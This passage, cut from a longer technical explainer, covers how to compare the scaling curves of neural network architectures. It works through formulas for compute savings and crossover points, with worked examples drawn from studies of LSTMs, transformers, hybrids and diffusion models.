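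Merrill and colleagues also projected how many tokens each architecture would need to reach a loss of 2.474, the lowest in their runs. They solved the surface for D:

D = (B / (2.474 − E − A/N^α))^(1/β)

The saving is the transformer's token count divided by the hybrid's. The last column repeats the calculation with the fixed-exponent values.

| Model size | Transformer tokens | Hybrid tokens | Saving, free fit | 95% interval | Saving, fixed exponents |
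|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 776.5 billion | 587.1 billion | 1.32 | 0.67–4.02 | 1.3 |
| 3 billion | 90.0 billion | 57.2 billion | 1.57 | 1.11–2.50 | 1.4 |
| 7 billion | 35.1 billion | 20.9 billion | 1.68 | 0.91–3.47 | 1.5 |
| 70 billion | 9.0 billion | 4.8 billion | 1.89 | 0.71–5.81 | 1.5 |

Merrill and colleagues report that the saving grows steadily with model size, from about 1.3 to 1.9. But of the six sizes they list, only the 3-billion-parameter size has an interval that excludes 1, which would mean no saving. It is also the only size at which both architectures stay within the 10 to 160 tokens per parameter that the runs covered. The 70-billion-parameter models would train on about a tenth of a token per parameter, far less than any developer would use. With fixed exponents, the saving levels off at about 1.5, so much of the projected growth depends on the choice of fit.

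The two fits also differ on the floor, E, which is lower for the hybrid than for the transformer in the free fit but higher in the fixed fit (1.597 compared with 1.569). Merrill and colleagues conclude that the hybrid's lower E in the free fit was probably an artifact, yet they use that fit to project savings. Taken literally, the fixed fit implies that the transformer would catch up somewhere above 10^24 FLOPs, but the intervals for E overlap in that fit too. Both architectures were trained on the same data, but neither fit gives them the same E.

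### What a paper needs to report

Readers can check a fit only if they know how the researchers made it. In their 2025 survey, Li and colleagues found that 45 of 51 papers gave a quantified scaling law, but only 28 described how they fitted the curve. Nineteen shared analysis code, and 17 provided the measured scores or model checkpoints.

Their checklist has four parts. The first covers the formula, its variables, and the reasons for choosing it. The second covers the training setup, including the number and sizes of the models, the data, the hyperparameters, and how the researchers counted parameters and FLOPs. The third covers which checkpoints the researchers used and whether they changed the measurements, for example by interpolating between them. The fourth covers the fit itself: the error measure, the optimizer and its settings, the starting values, and any test of the resulting law.

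Merrill and colleagues report most of these details, but their paper contains two versions of the fixed-exponent fit. The transformer's A is 71.8 in the text but 66.6 in the full table of coefficients, and the values of E also differ slightly. The values of B agree after rounding, so the main finding is unaffected. If the losses for all 105 points were published, other researchers could resolve the discrepancy and try a common E or the coupled surface.

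## Deciding whether architectures differ in slope or only in height

If two scaling curves differ only in height, the better architecture saves the same fraction of compute at every scale. If the new architecture has a larger exponent, and so a steeper slope, its compute-equivalent gain increases in proportion to

C^(1 − a₁/a₂)

where C is the old architecture's compute, a₁ is its exponent and a₂ is the new architecture's exponent. Gundlach and colleagues measured exponents of 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for transformers. With these values, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by 1.9. A threefold saving at 10^18 FLOPs would become a saving of more than 140-fold at 10^24. With parallel lines it would still be threefold.

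Only large differences in slope are easy to detect. These two exponents differ by 0.026, so the ratio of the two reducible losses changes by about 6 percent for every tenfold increase in compute, or about 0.15 nats at a reducible loss of 2.5 nats. An exponent difference of 0.004 would produce a change of only about 0.02 nats, not much more than the scatter in the ArchSpace measurements. A study that finds no difference in slope may therefore have missed a small one.

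### Evidence that only the height changes

Hestness and colleagues compared LSTMs with recurrent highway networks, which put each word through several processing steps within one layer. They trained both on 0.1 to 40 percent of a billion-word dataset and searched for the best model size at each amount of data. Loss fell with almost exactly the same exponent, 0.0656, for both networks. LSTMs with four layers were about 1.5 percent less accurate than those with two, but improved at the same rate as data increased. In speech recognition, two systems with very different encoders and decoders also had the same exponent, 0.299.

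These exponents relate error to data, and architectures with equal data exponents can still have different compute exponents. The best model size grew as D^0.69 for the two-layer LSTMs and the highway networks, where D is the amount of data, but as D^0.78 for the four-layer LSTMs. If compute C grows in proportion to model size times data, the loss falls as C^(-0.039) for the first group and C^(-0.037) for the four-layer LSTMs. The four-layer networks would therefore have a slightly flatter curve on a compute plot, even though the lines are parallel on the data plot.

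Translation gave a similar result. Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, trained three kinds of model to translate English into German, each with about 300 million parameters. One was a standard transformer with an encoder, which reads the source sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation. Another kept the transformer encoder but used an LSTM as the decoder. The last was a single transformer that learned to predict both the source text and the translation. They fitted the formula

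L(D) = α(1/D + c)^p

where α sets the height, p is the exponent and c reflects the limit that model size places on the loss. A single value of p described all three models closely, with separate values of α and c. While data is the main limit, the loss falls roughly as D^(-1/4), and a worse architecture can catch up with (α₁/α₂)^(1/p) times as much data. With p at 1/4, a value of α that is 5 percent higher calls for about 22 percent more data, whatever the target loss.

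The LSTM in this experiment was paired with a transformer encoder, so the result does not show how a purely recurrent model scales. Bansal and colleagues also matched the settings to the transformer's as closely as they could, and they caution that their finding may not hold for very different architectures.

Merrill and colleagues compared transformers with newer designs, Gated DeltaNet models and hybrids. They found no statistically clear difference in exponents among the three, but their intervals were too wide to rule out a sizable difference.

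### Early signs that transformers have a steeper slope

Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on the same text, in passages of 1,024 tokens, and measured the loss at each position in the passage. The LSTMs matched the transformers only near the start. Among transformers, the loss fell as a power law in a token's position, and larger models had larger exponents, which suggests that they recognize patterns in the earlier text more quickly. An architecture that makes poor use of distant text would miss a benefit that grows with model size, so its scaling curve could be flatter.

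Kaplan and colleagues did not measure that slope. They compared the architectures at equal non-embedding parameter counts and fitted no exponent for the LSTMs. The choice of axis can also reverse a ranking. In the same study, transformers that reused their layers did slightly better than standard ones at equal parameter counts but slightly worse at equal compute.

*Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (Droppo and Elibol, 2021) fit compute exponents for LSTMs and transformers trained to predict the next tenth of a second of recorded speech. The training data was 23,000 hours of voice commands and queries, and the loss was the absolute difference between predicted and actual sound features. Reducible loss fell with compute C as C^(-0.167) for LSTMs and C^(-0.197) for transformers. To halve it, an LSTM needed 63.5 times as much compute and a transformer 33.7 times. The LSTMs did better at small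 sizes, so the transformers' steeper slope implies a crossover at some larger size.

The same irreducible loss, 0.306, fitted both architectures, so the difference in slope does not come from using different irreducible losses. However, Droppo and Elibol used one learning-rate schedule for every size of both architectures, which can distort the two slopes by different amounts. They also reported no uncertainty for the slopes.

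### LSTMs and transformers on web text

Gundlach and colleagues made the most direct comparison for language. They trained LSTMs and two versions of the transformer on C4, a collection of web text, using the same tokenizer and 128-token passages. The transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs had 1.6 to 20.5 million. The modern transformer used current standard components. The older-style version reversed four changes made since 2017 to the activation function, normalization, position encoding and learning-rate schedule.

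Gundlach and colleagues based their LSTM on a strong recipe from 2017, with some adjustments. They used a single layer, because two layers gave a higher loss at every scale and a smaller exponent. They also removed dropout, which switches off random units during training to prevent overfitting. Removing it lowered the loss from 6.5 to 5.9 in a test at width 64.

The researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture, using the same procedure. At each of 11 widths, they tried eight rates in short runs, fitted a parabola to the losses and took the rate at its minimum. They then fitted a power law relating the best rate to model size and used it to set the rates for the main runs.

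The main runs used 40 tokens per parameter, about twice the usual compute-optimal ratio, so that each training curve would pass through its most efficient point before it ended. Gundlach and colleagues took the lowest loss at each amount of compute, starting at 10^16 FLOPs, subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9, and fitted a power law. The table also gives the increase in compute that each fit implies is needed to cut the reducible loss from 3.4 to 2.5 nats.

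| Architecture | Exponent | Coefficient | Increase in compute from 3.4 to 2.5 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 | 27 times |
| Older-style transformer | 0.089 | 74.9 | 32 times |
| One-layer LSTM | 0.067 | 39.7 | 98 times |

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. The gap widened because lowering the loss from 3.4 to 2.5 required a hundredfold increase in compute for the LSTM but less than a thirtyfold increase for the transformer.

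The two transformers had nearly parallel curves. Based on their exponents, the modern version's advantage grows by only about 10 percent for each tenfold increase in compute, so the four newer components mainly changed the curve's height. Replacing the AdamW optimizer with stochastic gradient descent with momentum also had little effect on the slope.

### How secure the LSTM slope is

The experiment covers a narrow range of compute, so both gaps depend on extrapolation. The 29-fold gap at a reducible loss of 2.5 requires extending the LSTM's fitted line to about 8 × 10^17 FLOPs, but the largest LSTM run used about 10^17 by the 6ND estimate. The 7.9-fold gap at a reducible loss of 3.4 requires extending the transformer's line to about 10^15 FLOPs, which is less compute than the fit covers. Using individual training curves instead of the fitted lines, Gundlach and colleagues get a 5.9-fold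 gap at 3.4.

The LSTM and the transformer both have data between about 10^16 and 10^17 FLOPs. Over this range, the LSTM's fitted reducible loss falls from 3.36 to 2.88 nats and the transformer's from 2.80 to 2.26, so the gap grows from 0.56 to 0.62 nats. If the LSTM's curve had the transformer's exponent, the gap would have shrunk to 0.45 nats. The evidence for different slopes in this range is therefore a difference of about 0.17 nats at the upper end, much larger than the differences between well-tuned transformers in the ArchSpace runs.

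The assumed irreducible loss, E, matters little if both architectures share it. Refitting the two lines through their values at 10^16 and 10^17 FLOPs gives exponents of 0.061 for the LSTM and 0.083 for the transformer with E at 1.6, and 0.074 and 0.106 with E at 2.2. The factor by which the gain grows with each tenfold increase in compute changes only from 1.8 to 2.0. Making the slopes equal by changing only the LSTM's E would require a value of about 2.8, which is 0.9 nats above the transformer's. When Gundlach and colleagues fitted E separately for each architecture, allowing values from 1.3 to 2.2, all the estimates were close to 1.9. This counts against a much higher E for LSTMs, though E is hard to estimate from models this small because their losses are far above it.

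The published intervals for the exponents, at most ±0.001, are too narrow. Many of the fitted points come from the same training curves, so they are not independent. Some come from partway through a run, before the learning rate had finished decaying. If transformers and LSTMs gain different amounts from the decay, their fitted slopes are biased by different amounts.

The learning-rate search has a similar weakness. The trial runs used 5 percent of the compute-optimal number of tokens, or about one token per parameter, while the main runs were 40 times as long, and the best learning rate often changes with training length. Even so, for a poor learning rate alone to explain the difference in slope, it would have to raise the loss of the larger LSTMs by about 0.17 nats more than that of the smaller ones. By comparison, keeping Qwen3.5's learning rate fixed over a hundredfold range of compute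 would have raised its loss by about 0.02 nats.

Other features of the LSTM setup may have held it back more. Gradients traveled back through at most 32 tokens, although passages were 128 tokens long, so the LSTM had little opportunity to learn to keep information for longer. Kaplan and colleagues found that transformers learn short-range patterns first and long-range ones later. If LSTMs do the same, the 32-token limit would hurt larger models with longer runs the most, which would flatten the LSTM curve. The 128-token passages favor the LSTM, however, because they leave out most of the positions where LSTMs fell behind in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment.

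The two architectures also changed shape differently as they grew. The transformers added layers in proportion to their width, from two layers at width 32 to 16 at width 256, while the LSTM always had one. At width 384, the LSTM's recurrent layer has about 1.2 million parameters, and its embedding table, which also serves as the output layer, has 19.3 million. Scoring the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary therefore takes about 94 percent of the LSTM's compute, compared with less than half in the largest transformer. A one-layer LSTM would need a width of about 6,300 and more than 600 million parameters before its recurrent layer used half of the compute, and its slope at that size could be quite different. A single layer was still a reasonable choice for small models. It beat two layers in direct tests, and Droppo and Elibol found that LSTMs work best with one layer for every 256 units of width.

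Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that undiscovered "golden" hyperparameters could shrink the gap or even change the slopes. The field took years to find good scaling recipes for transformers. Their transformer exponent of 0.093 falls within the range of 0.092 to 0.106 that they cite from Porian and colleagues, but they found very little research on scaling LSTMs to check their LSTM results against.

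Transformers had the steeper slope in both the speech and text experiments, which used different data, losses and training recipes, so the direction of the difference is probably right. Its size is much less certain. To account for past algorithmic progress, Gundlach and colleagues extend their lines to 2023 training budgets, about 100,000 times larger than those of their runs, and a small error in either slope produces a very large error over that distance.

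### Theories that derive the exponent from the data

Most theories of scaling predict that architectures trained on the same data will have the same exponent. Bahri and colleagues distinguish two regimes. In the first, the remaining error comes from random variation between training sets or between networks of limited width, and it shrinks with an exponent of 1 in dataset size or width for any architecture. In the second, the error depends on how finely the network divides its input space, and the exponent is about 4/d if the inputs vary along d dimensions and the network approximates a smooth function with linear pieces.

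When Bahri and colleagues trained small networks to imitate another network, the exponents followed this rule, but the relation was less clear on standard image datasets. Switching datasets or adding noise to the images changed the exponent strongly, while merging the image categories into broader ones did not, which supports the idea that the structure of the inputs sets the slope. In its simplest form, this theory predicts equal slopes for LSTMs and transformers on the same text. But d is the dimension of the representations a trained network forms, so the slopes could differ if this dimension differs between the two architectures.

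In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) assume instead that a model learns many separate skills and facts, each of which is either learned or not, starting with the most frequently used. Suppose the skill at rank k is needed for a fraction of tokens proportional to k^(-(α+1)), and learning any skill lowers the loss by the same amount on the tokens that use it. The reducible loss after learning n skills is then the sum over the skills still missing, which is proportional to n^(-α).

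If every skill takes the same number of parameters, the number of skills learned, n, grows in proportion to the parameter count N, so the loss falls as N^(-α). If every skill also needs the same number of relevant examples, a model trained on D tokens learns only the skills that appear in at least that many examples. This makes n proportional to D^(1/(α+1)), so the loss falls as D^(-α/(α+1)). Both exponents depend only on how often each skill is needed in the data. An architecture that needs fewer parameters or examples per skill therefore has a lower curve with the same slope.

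Michaud and colleagues built an artificial dataset of 500 small tasks whose frequencies followed a power law. Networks learned each task abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, but the average loss fell smoothly. In real language models, the loss on a few tokens dropped suddenly at one model size, but on most tokens it fell at several sizes, which suggests that most predictions depend on more than one skill.

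Later papers found problems with the model's details. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model predicts the parameter exponent accurately but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the model treats skills as independent, although some build on others.

Rare features can also make the exponents for parameters and data differ. Sous and Winer (2026), in *Asymmetric Scaling Laws from Sparse Features*, analyze data in which many useful features appear in very few examples. When data limits performance, most of the loss comes from features that never occurred in the training set, so the data exponent differs from the parameter exponent. The rarity of the features controls the size of this gap, so here too the slope comes from the data.

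Merrill and colleagues extended the skills model to explain how architecture affects scaling. They suppose that an architecture cannot express a fraction ε of the skills exactly. It may still approximate them, for example by memorizing common cases, but this takes more parameters and examples or leaves a higher loss. They prove that a more expressive architecture, with a smaller ε, has better coefficients and possibly a lower irreducible loss, but the same exponents. For example, if an architecture could not express one skill in ten, and approximating such a skill took ten times as many parameters, it would need 1.9 times as many parameters at every scale to match the loss of an architecture that could express every skill.

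The exponent stays constant because Merrill and colleagues assume that every skill has the same chance of being inexpressible, however rare it is, so inexpressible skills are spread evenly along the list. They advise against relying on the theory's exact quantitative predictions, and one of their own experiments may conflict with the theory. They tested a version of Gated DeltaNet without negative eigenvalues, which let the model's state change sign and are thought to make it more expressive. At 1 billion parameters, hybrids with and without negative eigenvalues had almost the same average error, 0.669 and 0.667 bits per byte respectively.

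The LSTM result does not fit the simple form of these theories, but the skills model can accommodate it if some skills take more parameters than others. Suppose rarer skills tend to need longer memory, and an LSTM uses parameters in proportion to k^g for the k-th most common skill. The first n skills then take a number of parameters roughly proportional to n^(1+g), and the parameter exponent falls from α to α/(1+g). Matching both compute exponents that Gundlach and colleagues measured would require g to be about 0.86, so an LSTM would need about seven times as many parameters for the 100th most common skill as for the 10th. Their experiment does not test whether the number of parameters per skill rises in this way.

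Scoring each token position separately, as Kaplan and colleagues did, could test whether limited memory makes the LSTM's curve flatter. If it does, the LSTM and the transformer should have similar slopes on the first tokens of a passage and increasingly different slopes on later tokens. If the slopes differ as much on early tokens as on later ones, memory is not the main cause, and the tuning and shape of the LSTMs become more likely explanations.

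## Calculating compute savings and the point where two curves cross

Once researchers have fitted a curve for each architecture, they can calculate how much compute the new one saves at a given scale and where, if anywhere, the curves cross and the ranking reverses. Estimates of savings within the range of the runs are much more reliable than estimates of crossovers, because a change in the third decimal place of an exponent can move a crossover by a factor of ten.

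### The savings formula

Suppose that both architectures have the same irreducible loss E. The old one has a reducible loss of k₁C^(−a₁) and the new one k₂C^(−a₂). If f(C) is the compute-equivalent gain, the new architecture needs C/f(C) to match the old one trained with C:

k₂(C/f)^(−a₂) = k₁C^(−a₁)

Solving for f gives

f(C) = (k₁/k₂)^(1/a₂) · C^(1 − a₁/a₂)

The gain does not depend on C only if the exponents are equal, in which case it is (k₁/k₂)^(1/a). A coefficient 5 percent lower gives a gain of 2.8 if both exponents are 0.05, but only 1.4 if both are 0.15, because even a small drop in loss takes a lot of compute on a flat curve.

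If the exponents differ, the gain changes with compute, so a gain figure means little unless the compute is stated. Rounding the exponents also matters. At a reducible loss of 2.5 nats, the fits that Gundlach and colleagues published give the transformer a gain of 25 over the LSTM instead of the reported 29, probably because the printed exponents have only three decimals.

A ratio of exponents is also different from a compute saving. *Bending the Scaling Law Curve in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) reports that a new recommendation model improved the exponent for training compute by a factor of 3.09. If both models follow pure power laws and start from equal performance, increasing the new model's compute 10 times helps it as much as increasing the old model's compute about 1,200 times (10^3.09).

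### How four model sizes become one speedup figure

In a standard transformer, each layer adds its output to a running sum, and later layers receive only that sum. Attention residuals let a layer draw selectively on the outputs of earlier layers. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (*Multi-Stream Attention Residuals*, 2026) extended this idea to four parallel streams, three of which also mix in nearby tokens. They report a 1.58× speedup over the standard design, compared with 1.35× for ordinary attention residuals and 1.30× for a method that carries several running sums.

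To get these figures, they trained mixture-of-experts models with 2.2, 3.8, 9.5 and 17.4 billion total parameters, using the same number of tokens for every method at a given size. They fixed E at 0.72 for all methods and fitted a straight line to log(L − E) against log C, where L is the final training loss. They then took each loss that the new design had reached and solved the standard design's line for the compute it would need:

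C = (A/(L − 0.72))^(1/β)

Here A and β are the standard design's coefficient and exponent. Dividing this compute by the compute the new design used gives one ratio per size, and the four ratios average 1.58.

The calculation relies on only one fitted curve, the standard design's, because it uses the new design's measured losses directly. That curve has to be extrapolated only a short way past its last point, since the new design's loss at the largest size was 2.7 percent below the standard design's.

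The choice of E has little effect on the compute estimate for the ArchSpace baselines. To match Qwen3.5's loss at 10^20 FLOPs, OLMo3 would need 1.30 times as much compute if E is 1.5, 1.33 times if it is 1.8 and 1.37 times if it is 2.1. A higher E makes the gap between the models a larger share of the reducible loss, but it also raises the fitted exponent, and the two effects nearly cancel.

The averaging is a bigger weakness, because readers cannot tell from one number whether the saving grows with scale. The four models have 15, 23, 15 and 28 layers, so the ladder alternates between wider and deeper models. A method that improves how layers share information may well save more in deep models. If so, the average mixes the effects of depth and size. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) also inverts fitted curves, but it gives the scale with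 the result, a gain of 1.55 at 10^20 FLOPs for its best design.

### The crossover formula

The curves cross where the gain equals 1. Setting the two reducible losses equal gives

C× = (k₂/k₁)^(1/(a₂ − a₁))

The difference between the exponents is usually a few thousandths, so the formula raises the ratio of the coefficients to a power in the hundreds. Suppose a new design has 5 percent more reducible loss than the old one at 10^18 FLOPs, and its exponent is 0.055 while the old design's is 0.050. The curves then cross at 10^18 × 1.05^200, or about 1.7 × 10^22 FLOPs. The next table keeps the 5 percent deficit and changes only the exponent gap.

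| Exponent gap | Crossover (FLOPs) |
|---|---|
| 0.004 | 2.0 × 10^23 |
| 0.005 | 1.7 × 10^22 |
| 0.006 | 3.4 × 10^21 |

Changing the gap by 0.001 moves the crossover by a factor of 5 in one direction and 12 in the other. A developer planning a run at 10^22 FLOPs would choose the old design in the first two cases and the new one in the third.

The mistake would have only a small effect, though. The curves are nearly parallel, which makes the crossover hard to locate but also means the two designs perform almost equally well near it. In this example, the gain is 0.41 at 10^18 FLOPs and grows by only 23 percent with each tenfold increase in compute. At ten times the crossover compute, the old design needs 23 percent more compute to match the new one. At 10^24 FLOPs, the gain is still only about 1.45.

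A sensitivity test that varies the exponents also has to hold the loss at a compute level within the data fixed, rather than the coefficient. A coefficient is the reducible loss at 1 FLOP, so changing the exponent alone rotates the line around a point 18 orders of magnitude below the data. The coefficients in this example have a ratio of 1.29. If a researcher keeps that ratio and changes the exponent gap to 0.004 or 0.006, the crossover moves to 6 × 10^27 or 3 × 10^18 FLOPs. Gundlach and colleagues saw the same effect when they varied the gap between their LSTM and transformer exponents by 25 percent. Their estimate of the total efficiency gain by 2023, 3,360-fold, ranged from 485 to 35,860 when they held the loss at 10^16 FLOPs fixed, and from 17 to 2.16 million when they held the coefficient fixed.

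Taking the two exponents from different papers is even less safe. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fits the same data twice and gets an exponent of 0.044 without an irreducible loss term and 0.065 with one. That difference is four times the gap between the exponents in the example above.

### What different irreducible losses do

If the floors E₁ and E₂ differ, the gain becomes

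f(C) = C · [(E₁ − E₂ + k₁C^(−a₁))/k₂]^(1/a₂)

When the new architecture has the higher floor, the bracket eventually reaches zero. At that point, the old architecture's loss is too low for the new one to match with any amount of compute, so the gain is undefined.

The curves cross wherever

E₂ − E₁ = k₁C^(−a₁) − k₂C^(−a₂)

The right side is the new architecture's lead in reducible loss. If the new architecture has the larger exponent, this lead starts negative, becomes positive at C×, reaches a maximum and then shrinks toward zero as both reducible losses vanish. A slightly higher floor for the new architecture therefore produces two crossings. The table shows the effect on models X and Y from the invented example in the first section, where Y has the steeper curve and its lead peaks at 0.06 nats near 2 × 10^22 FLOPs.

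| Y's floor minus X's (nats) | Y overtakes X (FLOPs) | X overtakes Y again (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.03 | 1.9 × 10^19 | Never |
| 0 | 5.1 × 10^19 | Never |
| +0.03 | 2.1 × 10^20 | 5.7 × 10^26 |
| +0.07 | Never | – |

Differences of this size are well within the error of a fitted floor. Parallel curves can also cross if the architecture with the lower coefficient has the higher floor, which is why the fixed-exponent fit for Olmo Hybrid implied that the transformer would eventually catch up. Unless there is a good reason to think two architectures have different floors on the same text, a second crossing is more likely to be an artifact of the fit than a real difference between the models.

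### From bootstrap samples to an interval

To get an interval for the crossover, a researcher resamples whole training runs for both architectures, refits both curves with the same rule for E, and calculates

log C× = (log k₂ − log k₁)/(a₂ − a₁)

for each sample. Each sample has to supply all four numbers together, because errors in a coefficient and its exponent largely offset each other. Combining the ends of four separate intervals would bring back the rotation problem.

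If the new architecture is behind at small scale and a sample gives it the smaller exponent, it never catches up in that sample. The formula still returns a crossing, but it is at some smaller compute, where the old architecture took the lead. Taking percentiles of the raw results would count this sample as an early crossover, when it should rank later than any finite value.

The 5 percent example shows the effect. The table treats the deficit at 10^18 FLOPs as known and assumes normally distributed errors in the exponent gap of 0.005.

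| Standard error of the gap | 95% interval for the gap | 95% interval for the crossover (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.004 to 0.006 | 3.5 × 10^21 to 1.9 × 10^23 |
| 0.001 | 0.003 to 0.007 | 1.1 × 10^21 to 9.3 × 10^24 |
| 0.003 | −0.001 to 0.011 | 8.9 × 10^19 to no upper limit |

In the last row, about 5 percent of samples have no later crossover. An accurate report therefore gives a lower limit on the crossover point and the share of samples in which the new design never overtakes the old one.

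Sometimes the data don't support even a lower limit on the crossover. With E at 1.8 for both ArchSpace baselines, the formula gives a crossover near 2 × 10^12 FLOPs, about a millionth of the smallest budget. Qwen3.5's exponent is larger by 0.002, with a 95 percent interval from −0.003 to 0.007. The five pairs of losses are compatible with a crossover below 10^17 or above 10^24 FLOPs, but not with one in between. In such cases, a paper should report that it found no crossover in the tested range and cannot locate one outside it. An interval for the difference in loss at a specific budget, like those for Olmo Hybrid, is more useful to a developer than C×.

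### A crossover that arrived early

None of these intervals accounts for a curve that bends beyond the range of the data. Xiao found a clear example when testing a set of changes to a transformer. The changes replaced the activation function with a gated one, widened the feed-forward layers, quadrupled the weight decay and normalized the gradients before they reached the optimizer. At small scale, they lowered the loss and made training less sensitive to the learning rate. Both versions kept the ratio of width to depth constant and trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

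Xiao fitted a power law plus a constant to five runs of each version, up to 40 exaFLOPs (4 × 10^19 FLOPs). The fits predicted that the original version would overtake the modified one between 4,000 and 5,000 exaFLOPs. It did so between 200 and 300 exaFLOPs, at least 13 times earlier. A team that relied on the forecast to plan a run of 1,000 exaFLOPs would have chosen the worse version.

The forecast was right about the direction but badly wrong about the scale. The modified version's results diverged from its predicted curve at about 300 exaFLOPs, less than ten times the compute used in the largest fitted run, while the original's results followed its curve until about 1,000. Each fit used three free parameters for five points, so it was unlikely to reveal a bend.

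The cause is still unknown. Gradient normalization may be harmful at large scale, or it may just need a different rule for scaling the learning rate. In the second case, the training recipe would be causing the crossover, and better tuning could remove it.

### Crossovers when data runs short

So far, more compute has meant more fresh text. If the supply of text is fixed, extra compute goes into larger models or repeated passes (epochs) over the same data. Architectures differ in how much they learn from repeated data.

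The best-known example of crossing curves compares masked diffusion models with autoregressive models. An early estimate was that diffusion models need 16 times as much compute as autoregressive models on fresh text. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares 100 models of each kind, trained on 25, 50 or 100 million unique tokens for up to 800 epochs. With 100 million tokens, the best autoregressive model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 epochs and overfit with longer training. The best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 epochs with no sign of overfitting.

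They describe the value of repeats with a formula for effective data:

D′ = U[1 + R(1 − e^(−(n−1)/R))]

U is the number of unique tokens, n is the number of epochs, and R sets how slowly repeats lose their value. However long training lasts, D′ cannot exceed U(1 + R). The fitted R was about 31 for autoregressive models and about 500 for diffusion models. Prabhudesai and colleagues then found the compute at which the two fitted laws give equal loss for each U, and drew a line through these points on a log-log plot:

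C× ≈ 192 · U^2.174

With 100 million unique tokens, diffusion catches up at 4.7 × 10^19 FLOPs, and each tenfold increase in unique data raises this threshold about 150-fold. Diffusion would therefore need a very large compute budget to catch up when unique text is plentiful.

The direction of this result is well supported, but the formula doesn't reliably predict the crossover in other setups. It is based on dataset sizes that span a fourfold range. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also found that the crossover came later with more unique data, as well as later with better data and earlier with larger models. But the paper's 1-billion-parameter diffusion model, trained on 1 billion unique tokens, overtook its autoregressive counterpart within a run of about 6 × 10^20 FLOPs, whereas the formula predicts a crossover at 7 × 10^21 FLOPs.

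The studies may disagree partly because they compared different things. Ni and colleagues matched model sizes and looked mainly at benchmark scores, which can keep improving after the validation loss starts to rise. The choice of benchmark also affects when the curves cross. When Ni and colleagues trained two 1.7-billion-parameter models on Python code, diffusion took the lead early on one pair of coding tests but only near the end of training on another. Losses are also hard to compare because the diffusion losses are upper bounds.

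Tuning adds further uncertainty. Both teams used settings developed for autoregressive models, and both think this may have handicapped diffusion. Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, object that Prabhudesai and colleagues did not tune the autoregressive models for each run, and settings that suit training for one epoch may not suit training for fifty. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that dropout on the attention weights and masking of input tokens did not help the autoregressive models, whereas Ni and colleagues found that similar measures did help, though not enough to close the gap.

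Huang and colleagues compared a latent feedback model with a standard transformer, tuning both at every model size and amount of unique data. Latent feedback passes the top-layer state of each token into the input for the next one. Most training steps need an extra forward pass, which raises the compute per token by a factor c of about 1.2. The feedback model therefore trains for fewer epochs than the transformer with the same compute and data.

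Their loss formula is a version of the coupled surface, E + (X^q + Y^q)^(1/q), where X = A/N^α is the size penalty, Y = B/D^β is the data penalty and D is effective data. Feedback works like having v times as many parameters, so it multiplies X by v^(−α). The lost epochs multiply Y by c^(εβ), where ε is 1 if those epochs were worth as much as fresh data and 0 if they were worth nothing. The two losses are equal when

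(X/Y)^q = (c^(qεβ) − 1)/(1 − v^(−qα))

The numerator on the right reflects the data given up, and the denominator reflects the capacity gained. As a run gets longer on the same text, Y falls, so the left side rises. Repeating the text also becomes less useful, so ε falls while v does not shrink, and the right side falls. The two sides can therefore be equal at only one budget. Under this formula, feedback does worse below that budget and better above it.

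For a model with 134 million parameters and 12.5 unique tokens per parameter, the fitted formula puts the crossover at 4.1 transformer epochs. The measured losses suggest an earlier crossover, near 3.3, because the feedback model's loss is 0.002 nats higher than the transformer's at three epochs and 0.004 lower at four. With 50 unique tokens per parameter, the formula gives 1.5 epochs and the measurements give about 1.4.

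The fit could not determine the irreducible loss, E. The estimate stayed at the lowest value allowed, 0.5, and when Huang and colleagues removed that limit, it fell to between 0 and 0.3 with no change in accuracy. The formula still predicted the gap between the two models at a held-out size of 778 million parameters to within 0.05 percent of the loss. Both models share E and almost every other coefficient, so most errors cancel in the difference.

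With 400 unique tokens per parameter and a budget of two epochs, feedback reached the transformer's loss with 44 to 48 percent less compute. With 12.5 unique tokens per parameter, it needed 8 percent more. But these figures compare models of the same size. According to the same fitted formula, a transformer c times larger, with equal compute and data, would have a loss 0.006 to 0.012 nats lower than the feedback model in every case used for the fit. A developer who can choose the model size would therefore find no crossover in this range. Feedback is useful when the model's size is limited by something else, such as the cost of running the finished model.

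## Testing the forecast with larger training runs

A curve that fits small runs closely can still mispredict larger ones. In Xiao's case, the curves crossed at less than a tenth of the compute the fits had predicted. To test a forecast directly, the researcher fixes every coefficient, writes down the predicted loss for a particular larger model size and token count, and only then trains the model and compares its loss with the prediction. Including the new run in the fit would pull the curve toward that run and hide part of the error.

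### Comparing the error with the gap

Papers usually give the forecast error as a percentage of the loss. At a loss of 2.5 nats, an error of 1 percent is 0.025 nats, which sounds small but is most of the lead that separates the two ArchSpace baselines. For a comparison, what matters is the error in the forecast gap:

error in the gap = (error for the old architecture) − (error for the new one)

Each error is the forecast loss minus the measured loss. The test needs a large run of each architecture, preferably at the same budget, because the comparison depends on the gap between their losses. If both forecasts are 0.03 nats too high, the forecast gap is still right, but if one is 0.01 too high and the other 0.01 too low, it is wrong by 0.02. The test supports choosing one architecture over the other only if the error in the gap is small compared with the gap itself.

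A missed forecast can also mean that something went wrong in the large run. In *Scaling Laws Under the Microscope*, Ivgi, Carmon and Berant (2022) trained small models that fill in masked words and stopped each run when its loss seemed to level off. Several runs ended with a higher loss than predicted from models of other sizes. When the researchers waited longer before stopping, the loss fell to the predicted value. Checking for such problems is useful, but it can bias a comparison if researchers fix only the runs of the architecture they hope will win.

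### Olmo Hybrid at 7 and 32 billion parameters

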